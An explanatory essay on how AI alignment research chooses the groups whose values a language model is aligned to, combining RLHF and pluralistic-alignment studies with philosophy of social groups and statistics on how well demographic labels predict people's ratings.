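# How to define the groups whose values an AI model is aligned to

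## What it means to align a model to a group

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Developers first train it on a large body of human writing, and it learns to reproduce the patterns in that writing, including the ugly ones. They then adjust it so that its replies are useful, do little harm and otherwise fit what people want or think right. This adjustment is called alignment, and the judgements, preferences or values that the model's behaviour should match are called the alignment target.

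People disagree about what a good reply is, so a developer can align a model to different targets. One is the average of everyone's judgements. Another option is to sort people into groups, estimate each group's judgements, and train toward those. Sorting requires a reference group, the set of people whose judgements determine whether the model counts as aligned, and a grouping rule, the criterion for membership in that set. Averaging also requires a reference group, because in practice "everyone" means the people the developer asked.

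### How people's judgements enter a model

The dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) breaks it into four steps. First, paid workers called annotators rank several replies to the same prompt. Second, if more than one annotator has ranked the same replies, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. Third, the developer uses the result to build a reward model, a second program that scores any possible reply. Fourth, the developer tunes the language model until it produces high-scoring replies more often. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the rankings.

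Human judgements are also used in other ways. In Constitutional AI, the developers write principles, and a language model applies them to replies instead of annotators. In a variant, Collective Constitutional AI, an outside group that the developers choose for its representativeness writes the principles. A prompt can also tell a trained model to answer as a member of some group would, which is called demographic conditioning if the group is a demographic one. Researchers often evaluate a model by comparing its answers with people's answers to a survey.

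At nearly all of these points, somebody has to decide how to group people. Sometimes this happens at recruitment. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gathered 233,319 comparisons for the Community Alignment dataset from annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and balanced each country's sample on age, gender and ethnicity. It can also happen at training. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate five replies each, then tuned separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black raters. Both sides of each pair contributed equally many ratings, so dataset size could not explain a difference between the models. The paired models differed by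 3.4 to 5.0 percentage points on the quality tested, which was toxicity for gender and emotional awareness for politics and race.

When a developer combines rankings, someone has to decide whether a minority's votes count the same as everyone else's or get extra weight. Written principles need a public to write or approve them, a prompt needs a label for the group, and an evaluation needs respondents.

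These points mostly involve different people. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the data workers who rate replies from developers, users, and people who are affected by a model without using it, such as patients whose doctor takes notes with one. Technical papers call the data workers' ratings "human preferences", though project managers and clients often choose which values the workers apply.

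Coyne argues that whether the make-up of the annotator pool matters depends on what annotators are for. If they extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, the pool should think like the designers and need not be representative. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an influential early RLHF system, worked this way. The researchers marked down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time, and acknowledged that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. If annotators instead provide evidence of what a community thinks, the pool should mirror that community. If they provide evidence about harm, variety matters more than proportion, because people in different positions notice different harms. In Coyne's remaining case, annotators have real authority, like a small legislature, and their legitimacy depends on the pool being a random and representative sample.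 Developers seldom state which of these roles they have in mind, so it is hard to say whether a given pool is a bad one.

### Preferences and values

A preference is a person's choice or ranking among given options. A value is a person's more general and lasting standard for judging what is good or important. Annotators supply preferences, while most discussions of alignment are about values.

An example from Zhang and colleagues shows the gap between preferences and values. A user types that they are struggling with a loss. One reply offers comfort in terms of the user's faith, and another says that healing takes time. Somebody who picks the religious reply may well do so out of piety, but they could also prefer its warmer prose or be guessing what a grieving relative would like to hear. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) criticizes preference data mainly for mixing values with other signals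 in this way. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) adds that preferences depend on a person's current understanding of the options, so someone who learns more may choose differently while caring about the same things.

The result also depends on which replies annotators can choose from. Zhang and colleagues found that when 21 current models each produced four candidate replies in the usual way, only 15% of the sets, on average, included a reply reflecting traditional values. Even carefully recruited religious annotators cannot choose such a reply if it is not in the set.

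Preferences still have advantages as an alignment target. People can say which of two replies is better before they can state a rule for it. *What are human values* says that people must be able to understand any replacement for preferences, use it to judge a model's behaviour, and reconcile their own version with other people's. Comparisons between replies easily meet the last two requirements, which probably explains much of their appeal.

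*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls the habit of defining values through preferences "preferentist" and describes it as dominant in both theory and practice. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 and found that 79% never define values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% name no specific group of people whose values the model should follow. These results are partly due to the sample, which they built from citations to four well-known papers on training models with human feedback, a method that relies on preferences. Their readers also agreed only about three times in four on whether a paper defines value. The 91% figure, which matters most for defining groups, is somewhat more reliable, because the readers agreed about 80% of the time on whether a paper names a group.

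### Three aims

Pluralistic alignment is research that treats disagreement as part of what a model should be aligned to, rather than as noise to average away. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defined three aims for it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates them with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose that 50% of residents want to expand them broadly, 30% want to expand them with exemptions, and 20% want no change.

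Under Overton pluralism, a model covers the range of reasonable views, so it lays out all three positions regardless of how much support each has. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant swaths of the population agree with it. This definition therefore also depends on which population is chosen, and a poorly chosen range of views leads the model to give false balance.

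Steerable pluralism means that a model follows a stated perspective. For example, a model told to put access for people with limited mobility first should reason from that priority throughout. Whether the perspective is a value or a group greatly affects how its answers can be checked. A reader can check an answer against a stated priority by thinking it through, but checking an answer given "as a wheelchair user" requires evidence of what wheelchair users think, and they will not all think the same. Wu and Bodhwani warn that when a model's answers change with the label, this shows only that the model responds to labels. Its answers may be moving toward a stereotype.

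Distributional pluralism means matching a population's spread of answers. If half of the population favours broad expansion, 30% favour exemptions and 20% favour no change, the model gives those answers in the same proportions when asked the question many times. This is useful to a researcher simulating an opinion poll, but odd in an adviser. The model also reproduces harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Sorensen and colleagues ask, without answering, who the target population is for a general product such as ChatGPT.

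### The formula and its missing piece

Wu and Bodhwani write the distributional aim as:

P_M(y|x,g) ≈ P_H(y|x,g)

Here x is a question, y is one of the possible answers, and g is the reference context, which in this case is the group. P_M(y|x,g) is the probability that the model gives answer y to question x when it stands in for g. P_H(y|x,g) is the proportion of people in g who give that answer. The sign between them means "roughly equal", and how close they must be depends on the distance measure the researcher picks. Researchers estimate P_H from a sample, so the target itself has some sampling error.

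In a simple unweighted survey, P_H is the number of people in g who chose y divided by the number in g who answered. Someone must identify who is in g before either number can be counted.

In an invented city of 100 residents, 50 want to expand the car-free streets broadly. They include 28 of the 40 residents who are under 40 years old and 27 of the 30 who own no car. A young resident without a car belongs to both of these groups as well as to the city. For that resident, the target for "expand broadly" is 0.5 if g is the city, 0.7 if g is people under 40, and 0.9 if g is people without cars. The formula doesn't specify how to group people, so someone has to choose a grouping rule before g is defined.

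Steering toward a group has the same gap, because the test measures whether the label brings the model's answers closer to P_H for that group.

### Four grouping rules

Four rules recur in the literature:

- Demographic category sorts people into classes, such as age bands, genders, races or education levels, that a survey or a state has defined.
- Nationality sorts them by country, in practice often the country where a survey reached them.
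- Self-identification leaves it to each person to state which group they belong to.
- Shared judgement sets prior labels aside and puts together people who judge alike, usually by means of a statistical method that finds the clusters, or latent groups.

Philosophers of social groups have argued at length over whether any of these picks out a group that is more than a set of people counted together.

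Most "demographic" data in this field is self-reported, so sorting people by demographic category usually relies on how they identify themselves. OpinionQA, the dataset that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, takes its labels from what respondents told the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. One of its prompts for steering a model reuses the wording of Pew's multiple-choice question. Ali and colleagues likewise collected gender, age, ethnicity and political orientation from their participants. Their baseline category for gender consists of people "identifying as she/her/hers", whom the results describe as female.

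In both cases, respondents chose their own category rather than having an official assign one, but the researchers controlled the list of options. A respondent who finds no option that fits must pick a wrong one or skip the question, and either way the dataset doesn't record the group they would have named. The choice between these two rules is therefore partly a choice about who writes the list.

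### How countries and demographic groups became the standard units

OpinionQA, one of two 2023 datasets that shaped much of the later work, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls of Americans. Santurkar and colleagues asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs these questions and compared each model's distribution of answers with those of 60 US demographic groups. The answers of OpenAI's feedback-trained models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and wealthy respondents. Prompting a model to answer as a member of a group usually brought its answers slightly closer to that group's, but it eliminated none of the disparities in how well the model matched different groups.

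Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic did the same for countries in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey, with the answers averaged by country. The tested model's answers were closest to those from the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When they asked it how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, it put 73.9% of its probability on "morally unacceptable", which about 31% of Russian respondents chose.

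Those models are long obsolete, but researchers still use the same units. Both teams sensibly chose surveys because experts had written the questions, multiple-choice answers are easy to score, and the responses were already labeled. But these reasons don't show that people who share a country or an age band share values. Durmus and colleagues conceded in a footnote that a national average hides a great deal of disagreement, and called using one a simplifying assumption. Two years later, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) still scored DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, country by country.

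Wu and Bodhwani's survey, which covers work public by 14 October 2026, gives the best picture of current habits. Of the 70 works they collected, 29 both pursue one of the three aims and test it against a definite set of real people. Some do so in more than one way, which makes 38 entries:

| Aim | Whole population | Country or region | Subgroup | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
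| Steerable | 0 | 7 | 9 | 16 |
| Distributional | 3 | 10 | 5 | 18 |
| Total | 7 | 17 | 14 | 38 |

Countries and subgroups account for 31 of the 38 entries, and OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA supply five. The zeros in the top row mean that no eligible work examined which views on a contested question count as reasonable within a country or subgroup.

The table is a poor guide to how often researchers group people by shared judgement. Wu and Bodhwani's coding rules exclude work on latent clusters, values, online communities, roles and personas unless it also tests its model against a population, a country or a social or demographic subgroup. Much of the research on shared judgement is therefore among the other 41 works. A single coder classified the works, and another would no doubt have classified some differently. The table also has no column for self-identification, so "subgroup" covers both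 labels that people chose freely and labels they ticked on a pollster's list.

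## What makes a set of people a group

The distributional formula works for any set of people g. A city of 100 residents contains 2^100 − 1 such sets, more than 10^30, and in principle one could calculate the share of each that favours car-free streets. Hardly any of these sets would strike anyone as a group. Philosophers and sociologists disagree about what distinguishes the few that do, and about who belongs to them when a person disagrees with everyone around them about their own membership.

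*Five Faces of Oppression* (Young, 2014) mentions French Jews who had assimilated so fully that they had no specifically Jewish identity. The Vichy regime, which governed France in collaboration with Germany from 1940, marked them as Jews anyway. Under a statute of October 1940, a schoolteacher who practised no religion and felt simply French, but had three Jewish grandparents, would have counted as a Jew and could no longer have taught in a state school. Whether this teacher belonged to the group is a hard question for every theory of what makes a set of people a group.

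### Categories and groups

The sociologist Brubaker (2002), in *Ethnicity without groups*, uses "group" only for people who interact, recognise one another as members, feel solidarity and can act together. A category is just a class into which somebody sorts people, though it may become the basis of a group. Brubaker calls overlooking this difference "groupism", as when people talk about Serbs or Hispanics as if each were a bounded, uniform body with its own interests and will.

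Brubaker's main example is Cluj, a Romanian city with a large Hungarian minority. After communism fell, its nationalist mayor removed bilingual signs and accused Hungarians of planning an attack, while a Hungarian party demanded, among many other things, a separate Hungarian university. This looked like a conflict between two groups only from a distance. Most Hungarians voted for the party but knew its programme only vaguely, and when a sociologist surveyed Hungarian students in the city, more preferred Hungarian-language teaching inside the existing university than a separate one. When the mayor began an archaeological dig beside a statue that many Hungarians regarded as theirs, a leading figure in the party joked about going along to help dig. In Târgu Mureș, a city in the same region, the categories did harden into groups for a time, when a dispute over a high school and the local government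 grew into two days of street fighting that killed at least six people, but the feeling later faded.

A developer who asked the party what the Hungarians of Cluj thought would have got the wrong answer on the university question. Brubaker similarly regards the five racial blocs in official American statistics, with the partial exception of African Americans, as categories that government offices and political entrepreneurs keep in use.

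Ethnicity is still real. Cluj has state schools that teach in Hungarian, and they shape whom their pupils befriend and often whom they marry, whether or not the pupils care about nationalism. On this view, the Vichy teacher was in a category that a state enforced with terrible consequences, but we can't infer the teacher's loyalties or opinions from that.

Brubaker and Cooper (2000), in *Beyond "identity"*, distinguish two uses of words like "race" and "nation". People use them every day as categories of practice, to understand themselves and to treat others in certain ways. Researchers may also use them as categories of analysis, to explain what people do. Brubaker and Cooper don't object to a word having both uses, only to switching from one to the other without noticing. For example, a developer who records that some annotators call themselves Black is recording a practice. If the developer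 then tunes a model on those annotators' ratings and calls the result Black people's values, they have started to use the category as an explanation and need evidence for it.

### Social groups and series

Young's definition of a group is less demanding than Brubaker's. Young calls any classification of people by an attribute, such as eye colour or the make of their car, an aggregate. An association is an organisation that people form and join, such as a club or a union. Members of a social group, by contrast, feel an affinity because they share experiences or a way of life. They normally find themselves in the group without having joined, which Young calls "thrownness", after Martin Heidegger. They can leave the group or change what it means, but doing so feels like a change in who they are, because the group has partly shaped them, including how they reason and evaluate.

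If Young is right, a group label should carry some information about values, though perhaps not much. Young denies that members share any common nature, and points out that Black Americans differ by age, gender, class, sexuality and region, as people in the wider society do. Developers would need to measure how much information about values a label carries.

Young was partly answering the philosopher George Sher, who had argued that there are as many groups as there are combinations of people, so special attention to racial or sexual groups is favouritism. Young replies that a shared history, a social status and people's own identification distinguish these groups from mere combinations. This is a decent reply to Sher, but it makes the Vichy teacher hard to classify. If identification defines the group, the teacher was outside it in 1940. But Young also says that outsiders can identify a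 group whose members are unaware of being one, in which case the teacher had belonged to it all along.

The article *Young, Gilbert, and Social Groups* criticises Young's categories as arbitrary and inconsistent, and recommends the work of the philosopher Margaret Gilbert instead. Gilbert holds that people form a group when they jointly commit themselves to something as a "we", as two people do when they set out on a walk together. By this definition, the teacher was not a member of the group, having committed to nothing. The definition would also exclude most of what alignment researchers call groups, such as women under thirty, who have never jointly committed to anything.

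Young's *El género como serialidad* (2021), the Spanish translation of a 1994 essay about women, has a better answer. It starts from the dilemma that feminist politics has to speak of women as some kind of collective, but every list of what women share leaves some women out. Finer categories, such as white women or working-class women, don't solve this, because each is as mixed as the one it replaced, and anyone who keeps splitting ends up with individuals. Splitting also hides relations between people in different categories. The man who harasses a working-class woman at work may well be a middle-class professional, so comparing her only with working-class men misses much of how her gender affects her life.

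Young's solution uses the idea of a series from Sartre's *Critique of Dialectical Reason* (1960). People waiting for a bus are a series. They may share no history, values or sense of belonging, and only the bus and the habits of queuing connect them. If the bus never comes, they may start to complain together and share a taxi. They are then a group in Sartre's sense, because they have a common project. For Young, women are a series because practices and objects such as the division of work, clothes and pronouns put them in a similar position, whatever they think about it. In the same way, a statute and a list of forbidden jobs put the teacher in a series with thousands of strangers.

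A critic can object that this only replaces one difficulty with another, because someone must still say which practices define the series. The objection has some force, but looking up a statute or a hiring record is easier for a researcher than finding an essence.

### Labels, loops and plural identities

The philosopher Ian Hacking uses the term "looping effect" for cases where classifying people changes them, and those changes force the classification to change. *Making Up People* (2006) describes psychiatrists who began to diagnose multiple personality around 1970. Early patients had two or three personalities, but within a decade the average was 17. Experts revised their description of the condition, and later patients then had a new description to match.

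The teacher could have gone through such a loop. Young writes that the assimilated French Jews "discovered" themselves as Jews and came to feel an affinity with one another, so a teacher who rejected the label in 1940 may have embraced it by 1944. A rule for sorting people into groups can therefore change the groups, at least when the people being sorted know about the rule and care about it.

Kwame Anthony Appiah's *The Ethics of Identity* (2005) divides a social identity into three parts: a label with public criteria for applying it, some people's identification with that label, and the treatment people receive because of it. The teacher had the label and the treatment but did not identify with the label. Most survey datasets record only which box a person ticked, which is closest to identification and gives little information about treatment. Appiah also worries that labels can come with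 scripts for how a proper member should live. Prompting a model to answer as a gay man or an old woman comes close to asking for such a script. His other worry is that official recognition can freeze an identity that would otherwise have kept changing.

In *Identity and Violence* (2006), Amartya Sen discusses how everyone belongs to many groups at once. A vegetarian linguist would choose dinner mainly as a vegetarian but a lecture mainly as a linguist. Sen argues that people should use reason to decide which affiliation matters in a given setting, and that treating one affiliation as the whole person is mistaken and dangerous. The young resident without a car belongs to two groups that gave different targets on car-free streets, and Sen would let the resident say which group matters more. Appiah puts more emphasis on how people must build their identities from labels that others have made.

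Sen acknowledges that the freedom to rank one's own identities may mean little when others act on a different ranking. As a boy in Dhaka, he saw a Muslim day labourer, Kader Mia, stagger into the family's garden with fatal stab wounds. Mia had gone looking for work in a mainly Hindu area during the riots of the 1940s, and his killers attacked him because he was Muslim, regardless of how he ranked his own identities. Sen also points out that the victims on both sides were mostly poor labourers, so class had a lot to do with who died, even though the rioters spoke only of religion.

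### Position against identification

If label, treatment and identification can pick out different people, a definition has to settle who is a member. Sally Haslanger, in *Gender and Race* (2000), chooses treatment, seeking the concept most useful for fighting injustice. A woman is then someone whom others systematically subordinate because of bodily features, real or imagined, that they take as evidence of a female role in reproduction. The definition of race is parallel, but the features are ones that people take as evidence of ancestry from some region. This is membership by ascription, in which others place a person in a category whether or not the person agrees. The teacher belongs, or very nearly does, though Vichy officials went by grandparents more than by bodily features. Someone whom nobody subordinates is not a woman in this sense, an odd consequence that Haslanger accepts because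 the definition is meant to pick out subordination.

Katharine Jenkins replied in *Amelioration and Inclusion* (2016) that Haslanger's definition leaves out trans women whom everyone takes for men, since nobody subordinates them as women, and that a concept meant to serve justice should not exclude them. Jenkins keeps Haslanger's concept, calling it gender as class, and adds a second one of equal standing, gender as identity. Roughly, a person has a female gender identity if they have the kind of internal "map" that guides someone others class as a woman. Such a person may ignore the expectation that women shave their legs, but still experiences it as applying to them.

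Suppose a trans man's managers see him as a woman, a classification he rejects, and pass him over for promotion for that reason. Haslanger's definition counts him as a woman. Jenkins can say both that he is a man by identity and that his managers class him as a woman, which fits the case better than either statement alone. A staff survey that records only his identity would correctly list him as a man but leave out the reason he lost the promotion.

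Jenkins's distinction between the class and identity concepts doesn't settle which one to use for a given purpose. The two are also not fully independent, because the map in the identity concept is a map of what members of the class experience. Whether people should have the final word on their own identity is a separate question about authority.

### Three purposes

Haslanger asks what a concept is for, which is a good question to put to developers who use the concept of a group. They have used groups to predict what people value. They can also use groups to protect people from harms they share, or to give people a say in how a model behaves. Groups need to be defined differently for each of these purposes.

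For prediction, a group label only needs to pick out people whose distribution of answers, P_H(y|x,g), differs from the whole population's. The members need not know of one another, and even shoe size could define a group if it correlated with the answers. For protection against harm, the members must be exposed to the same treatment, but they can disagree about everything. Giving people a voice requires more, because someone must be able to speak for them and they must be able to contradict or replace that person.

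Race can be the right category for checking who is harmed even when it doesn't predict people's opinions. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) cites evidence that some models disproportionately label posts in African American English as toxic. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of Black users and 60% of white users want a platform to remove insulting posts, so race doesn't predict opinions on this question. The platform's filter wrongly removes 12% of the harmless posts by Black users and 4% of those by white users. If Black users write a tenth of all harmless posts and white users write the rest, the overall error rate is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.8%, which looks tolerable. A developer who had dropped race from the data because it didn't predict opinions would not see that the filter wrongly removes Black users' harmless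 posts at three times the rate of white users'.

Dialect might be an even better unit here, since not all Black Americans write in African American English and some people who aren't Black do. The auditor should start with whatever causes the error. But the audit should still include race, because how unjust the error is depends partly on whether the people it affects are already losing out elsewhere.

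Conversely, people who like blunt replies may form a cluster that predicts ratings very well, even though nobody mistreats them for that preference and they don't need anyone to represent them.

Groupism does most damage when deciding who speaks for a group. Brubaker observes that organised action can target a whole category of people much more easily than the whole category can take such action. The mayor of Cluj could insult all Hungarians at once, but only an organisation could make demands in their name, and its demand about the university was not the first choice of most students in the survey. A random sample of the category would have predicted its members' opinions better, but it could not have spoken for them, because people who fill in a questionnaire have not authorised anything. The label "Jewish" was probably a poor guide to the teacher's values, though an excellent guide to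 the danger the teacher was in. A rabbi who spoke for French Jews would have had a doubtful claim to speak for the teacher.

Someone who shares Appiah's worry could answer that counting harms by race helps keep race in use as a social category. The distinction between practice and analysis answers part of this worry, since an auditor can record that people treat one another differently by race without believing that races have values. Hacking's loop is harder to avoid, though using the category in the audit and keeping it out of the prompt would probably help.

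### Standpoints

Standpoint theory, which comes from feminist philosophy, explains why asking two groups may be worth the money even when they hold the same opinions. Fazelpour and Fleisher set out its three theses. The first is that what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation. The second is that a standpoint is a set of resources for knowing, such as concepts and habits of attention, that people achieve by reflecting together on oppression and resisting it. The third is that such a standpoint can give them an advantage in knowing about some subjects.

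The argument concerns what people notice, which opinion surveys hardly measure. Nearly everyone may agree that a platform should remove hate speech, but far fewer may recognise a coded insult. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of a Black woman in the United States who can see that the seemingly flattering image of the "Strong Black Woman" is a harmful stereotype. Someone without her concepts could hold the same opinions about racism and fail to recognise the stereotype.

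Majority voting often discards knowledge that few annotators have. Suppose one annotator in five recognises a certain coded insult. If a random panel of five decides the label by majority, it will get it right about 6% of the time. If the developer recruits more annotators who recognise the insult, until they make up two in five, that rises to still only about 32%.

Recruiting by demographic category may not achieve even that. Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that people have to develop a standpoint. Members of a marginalised group are more likely to have one, but outsiders can acquire it by taking part in the group's own inquiry. If the new annotators belong to the right category but have never had the chance to develop the relevant expertise, the panel stays at 6% and the developer wrongly believes the problem is solved. Fazelpour and Fleisher therefore recommend working with community leaders,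 civil society organisations and advocacy groups.

Cluj is a reason for caution here. An advocacy group may know a great deal about how people suffer and still misjudge what they want, so its expertise doesn't entitle it to speak for them. A developer that decides in advance which organisations have the standpoint may also end up hearing from the ones it already agrees with. Fazelpour and Fleisher also suggest asking annotators for their reasons, which gives some protection because others can then examine an explanation of why a phrase is an insult. They add that a similar argument for listening to dissent can rest on the weaker premise that people in different situations have different evidence. This premise is much harder to deny than the full theory, and it may be all a developer needs for annotation.

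### The view from everywhere

John Rawls asked people to choose principles of justice behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, gender or talents. In the draft paper *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) doubts that anyone can do this, because a wealthy person who imagines the veil has still lived a wealthy life. A language model has lived no such life, and it has learned from the writing of rich and poor, believers and unbelievers. Its judgements might therefore amount to a "view from everywhere", which reaches impartiality by combining many identities instead of removing them. If that worked, developers would have less reason to sort people into groups.

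Neuman cautions that a model may recommend helping the worst off because it reasons as Rawls hoped, or because it is averaging its training text, repeating the outlook of educated English-language institutions, or using the vocabulary that its developers rewarded. The prose could look much the same in each case, so Neuman proposes experiments to tell them apart. A researcher would give a model the same dilemma with no identity, with an assigned one, and with the instruction that it does not know which position it will occupy. Other versions would use invented peoples, or a society where the historically dominant group is now the poorest, to test whether the model follows actual disadvantage or familiar labels. The abstract mentions data comparing people with models, but the draft reports none, so the view from everywhere is still a hypothesis.

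In the draft, Neuman accepts more of standpoint theory's reasons for consulting people than the title suggests. Neuman grants that social identities can reveal harms that are invisible from an abstract standpoint, and that much of what models learn about marginalised groups comes from outsiders' descriptions. Neuman also argues that even an accurate simulation of a community would not fulfil a government's duty to consult it, because people have political standing as well as opinions, and calls replacing consultation with simulation "technocratic ventriloquism".

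A model may well have learned the concepts that people developed while resisting oppression, since those concepts appear in print. Standpoint theorists would reply that a model could know the word for a stereotype and still fail to recognize the stereotype in a new form. Comparing models with experienced annotators on new examples of hate speech could test this.

Neuman's own tests also depend on categories, which a view from everywhere might seem to make unnecessary. To test whether a model treats people alike, a researcher has to swap one label for another while keeping the people's circumstances the same, and somebody has to choose the labels.

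## How well demographic categories capture values

Most of the evidence on how well demographic labels predict people's values comes from ratings of texts for offensiveness, politeness and similar qualities, because several public datasets record each rater's age, gender, race and education. These ratings judge particular texts, so they are only indirect evidence of a person's broader values. They show that how informative a label is depends heavily on whether a developer wants to predict one person's ratings or the average of many people's.

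### The ecological fallacy

*Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) used the 1930 US census to show how badly group figures can mislead about individuals. Across the census's nine regions, those with a larger share of immigrants had a smaller share of people who could not read, a strong correlation of −0.62. Across individuals, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.12, and 9.9% of immigrants were illiterate, against 3.1% of the native-born. The regional figures suggested the opposite because immigrants had tended to settle in regions where more of the native-born could read.

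Group figures can overstate how strongly two traits are correlated among individuals, even when they get the direction right. The shares of Black and illiterate residents correlated at 0.95 across the nine regions and 0.77 across the 48 states, but race and illiteracy correlated at only 0.20 across individuals. Regional totals show how many residents are Black and how many are illiterate, but not how many are both.

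The ecological fallacy is the error of inferring what an individual thinks from their group's average. Alignment researchers are usually better able to avoid it than someone with only regional totals, because they have each person's ratings alongside that person's demographic label. They can still commit it by treating a real difference between two group averages as a description of the groups' members.

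Suppose two groups are the same size, and 40% of group A and 60% of group B call a certain comment offensive. A developer who knows nothing about a rater can guess their answer correctly only 50% of the time. If the developer knows the rater's group, the best guess is "not offensive" for anyone in A and "offensive" for anyone in B, which is still right only 60% of the time.

The group label explains 4% of the variance in these answers, and the other 96% is variation within the groups. If "offensive" counts as 1 and "not offensive" as 0, and half of all raters choose each, the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average is 0.1 away from the overall average, so the variance between the groups is 0.1² = 0.01, which is 4% of 0.25. Two raters from the same group agree 52% of the time, compared with 48% for two raters from different groups.

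The gap between the groups is still real and easy to detect. With 100 raters from each group, the 20-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so the groups would come out in the wrong order in only about 1 in 500 such samples.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 60% of one and 40% of the other agree with a statement. The share of variance in answers that the group label explains is the square of the gap, 0.2² = 4%. A small figure for variance explained in a study can therefore reflect a large difference between groups, since a 20-point gap would be a landslide in an election.

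### Predicting one person

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn to predict individual ratings from demographic labels. They combined five datasets, with a total of 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people in the United States, who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. They trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, on four kinds of input: the text alone; the text with the rater's age, gender, race and education; the text with an ID number for the rater; and the text with both the demographic labels and the ID.

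Demographic labels helped the model predict how raters in its training data would judge new texts. The rater's ID number helped much more, and adding the labels to the ID made no real difference. For raters who weren't in the training data, the labels gave almost no improvement over the text alone.

To find out why labels help a model only with people whose ratings it was trained on, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters whose combination of the four attributes was unique in the test data with raters who had a common combination. The gains were largest for raters with unique combinations, and there was no consistent gain for the others. If only one rater is an Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, that description identifies him, so the model can learn how he rates without learning anything about Asian men or graduates. A developer who tests a model on the people who supplied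 its training data can easily mistake this for knowledge about groups.

This result comes almost entirely from one small model, although a smaller check with Mistral 7B gave the same pattern. All the raters were American, and the four attributes leave out religion, politics and much else. Fleisig and colleagues found the opposite in 2023, when demographic labels worked better than ID numbers, and nobody has fully explained the difference. Still, the four labels gave no gain for new people, which suggests they don't help much in predicting how somebody will judge a text. A person's past ratings are a better guide, and so is a value profile, a short written description of what the person cares about.

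### Predicting a group

Orlikowski and colleagues scored their models on one person's rating at a time, which is where labels look worst. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, compared predictions for individuals, for demographic groups and for everyone who rated a text. They write a single person's judgement as a sum of three parts:

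y = c\*(x) + δ\*(x, z) + ε

Here y is 1 if the person calls text x offensive and 0 if not. The baseline c\*(x) is the share of a broad population that would call it offensive. The demographic deviation δ\*(x, z) is how far the share among people with demographic profile z differs from that baseline. The residual ε is the part of this person's judgement that the profile doesn't explain, and it averages zero among people with the same profile.

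In the invented example, the baseline is 0.5 and the deviation for group B is +0.1. A member of B who finds the comment offensive has a residual of +0.4, because 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1. A member who doesn't has a residual of −0.6. Since 60% of B find the comment offensive and 40% don't, the residuals average to zero across the group, but each member's residual is at least four times as large as the group's deviation.

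Now suppose that a model predicts the average judgement of n people. If their residuals are independent and have the same variance σ², the expected squared error is

(the model's own error) + σ²/n

A better model can reduce the first term, but demographic information can't reduce the second, which depends on individual differences and shrinks only as n grows. In group B, σ² is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A model that ignores the label predicts 0.5 and misses the group's true average by 0.1, so the first term is 0.1² = 0.01. For a model that uses the label perfectly, the first term is zero.

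| People averaged (n) | Error ignoring the label | Error using the label | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 4% |
| 10 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.0124 | 0.0024 | 81% |

The label reduces error by 0.01 in every row. It is as informative about one person as about 100, but the improvement is hard to see for one person because there is so much noise.

Real labels behave much like this one. Across three datasets of offensiveness and safety ratings, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that no single demographic axis, such as age or gender, explained more than 6.2% of the variation in how people rated the same text. The highest figures in the other two datasets were 1.7% and 2.6%. Two raters from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two raters from different groups, while overall agreement was between 63% and 71%. The 6.2% comes from a dataset that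 covers 21 countries and includes country as an axis, so the figure for age or gender alone may be lower. By the squared-gap rule, 6.2% would correspond to a gap of about 25 points between two equal groups, and 1.7% to about 13 points. These equivalents are rough because most axes have more than two groups and most texts don't split people evenly, but they show that an axis can explain little of the variation even when its groups differ enough that a developer should care.

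The models' results follow the same pattern. When Wang, Zhang and colleagues prompted nine models to predict individual ratings, adding the rater's profile left accuracy at about 59%, where 50% is chance. When they trained four smaller models on the task, profiles made individual predictions slightly worse. But profiles reduced the prompted models' squared error from 0.263 to about 0.23 for groups, and from 0.191 to about 0.13 for the whole population of raters.

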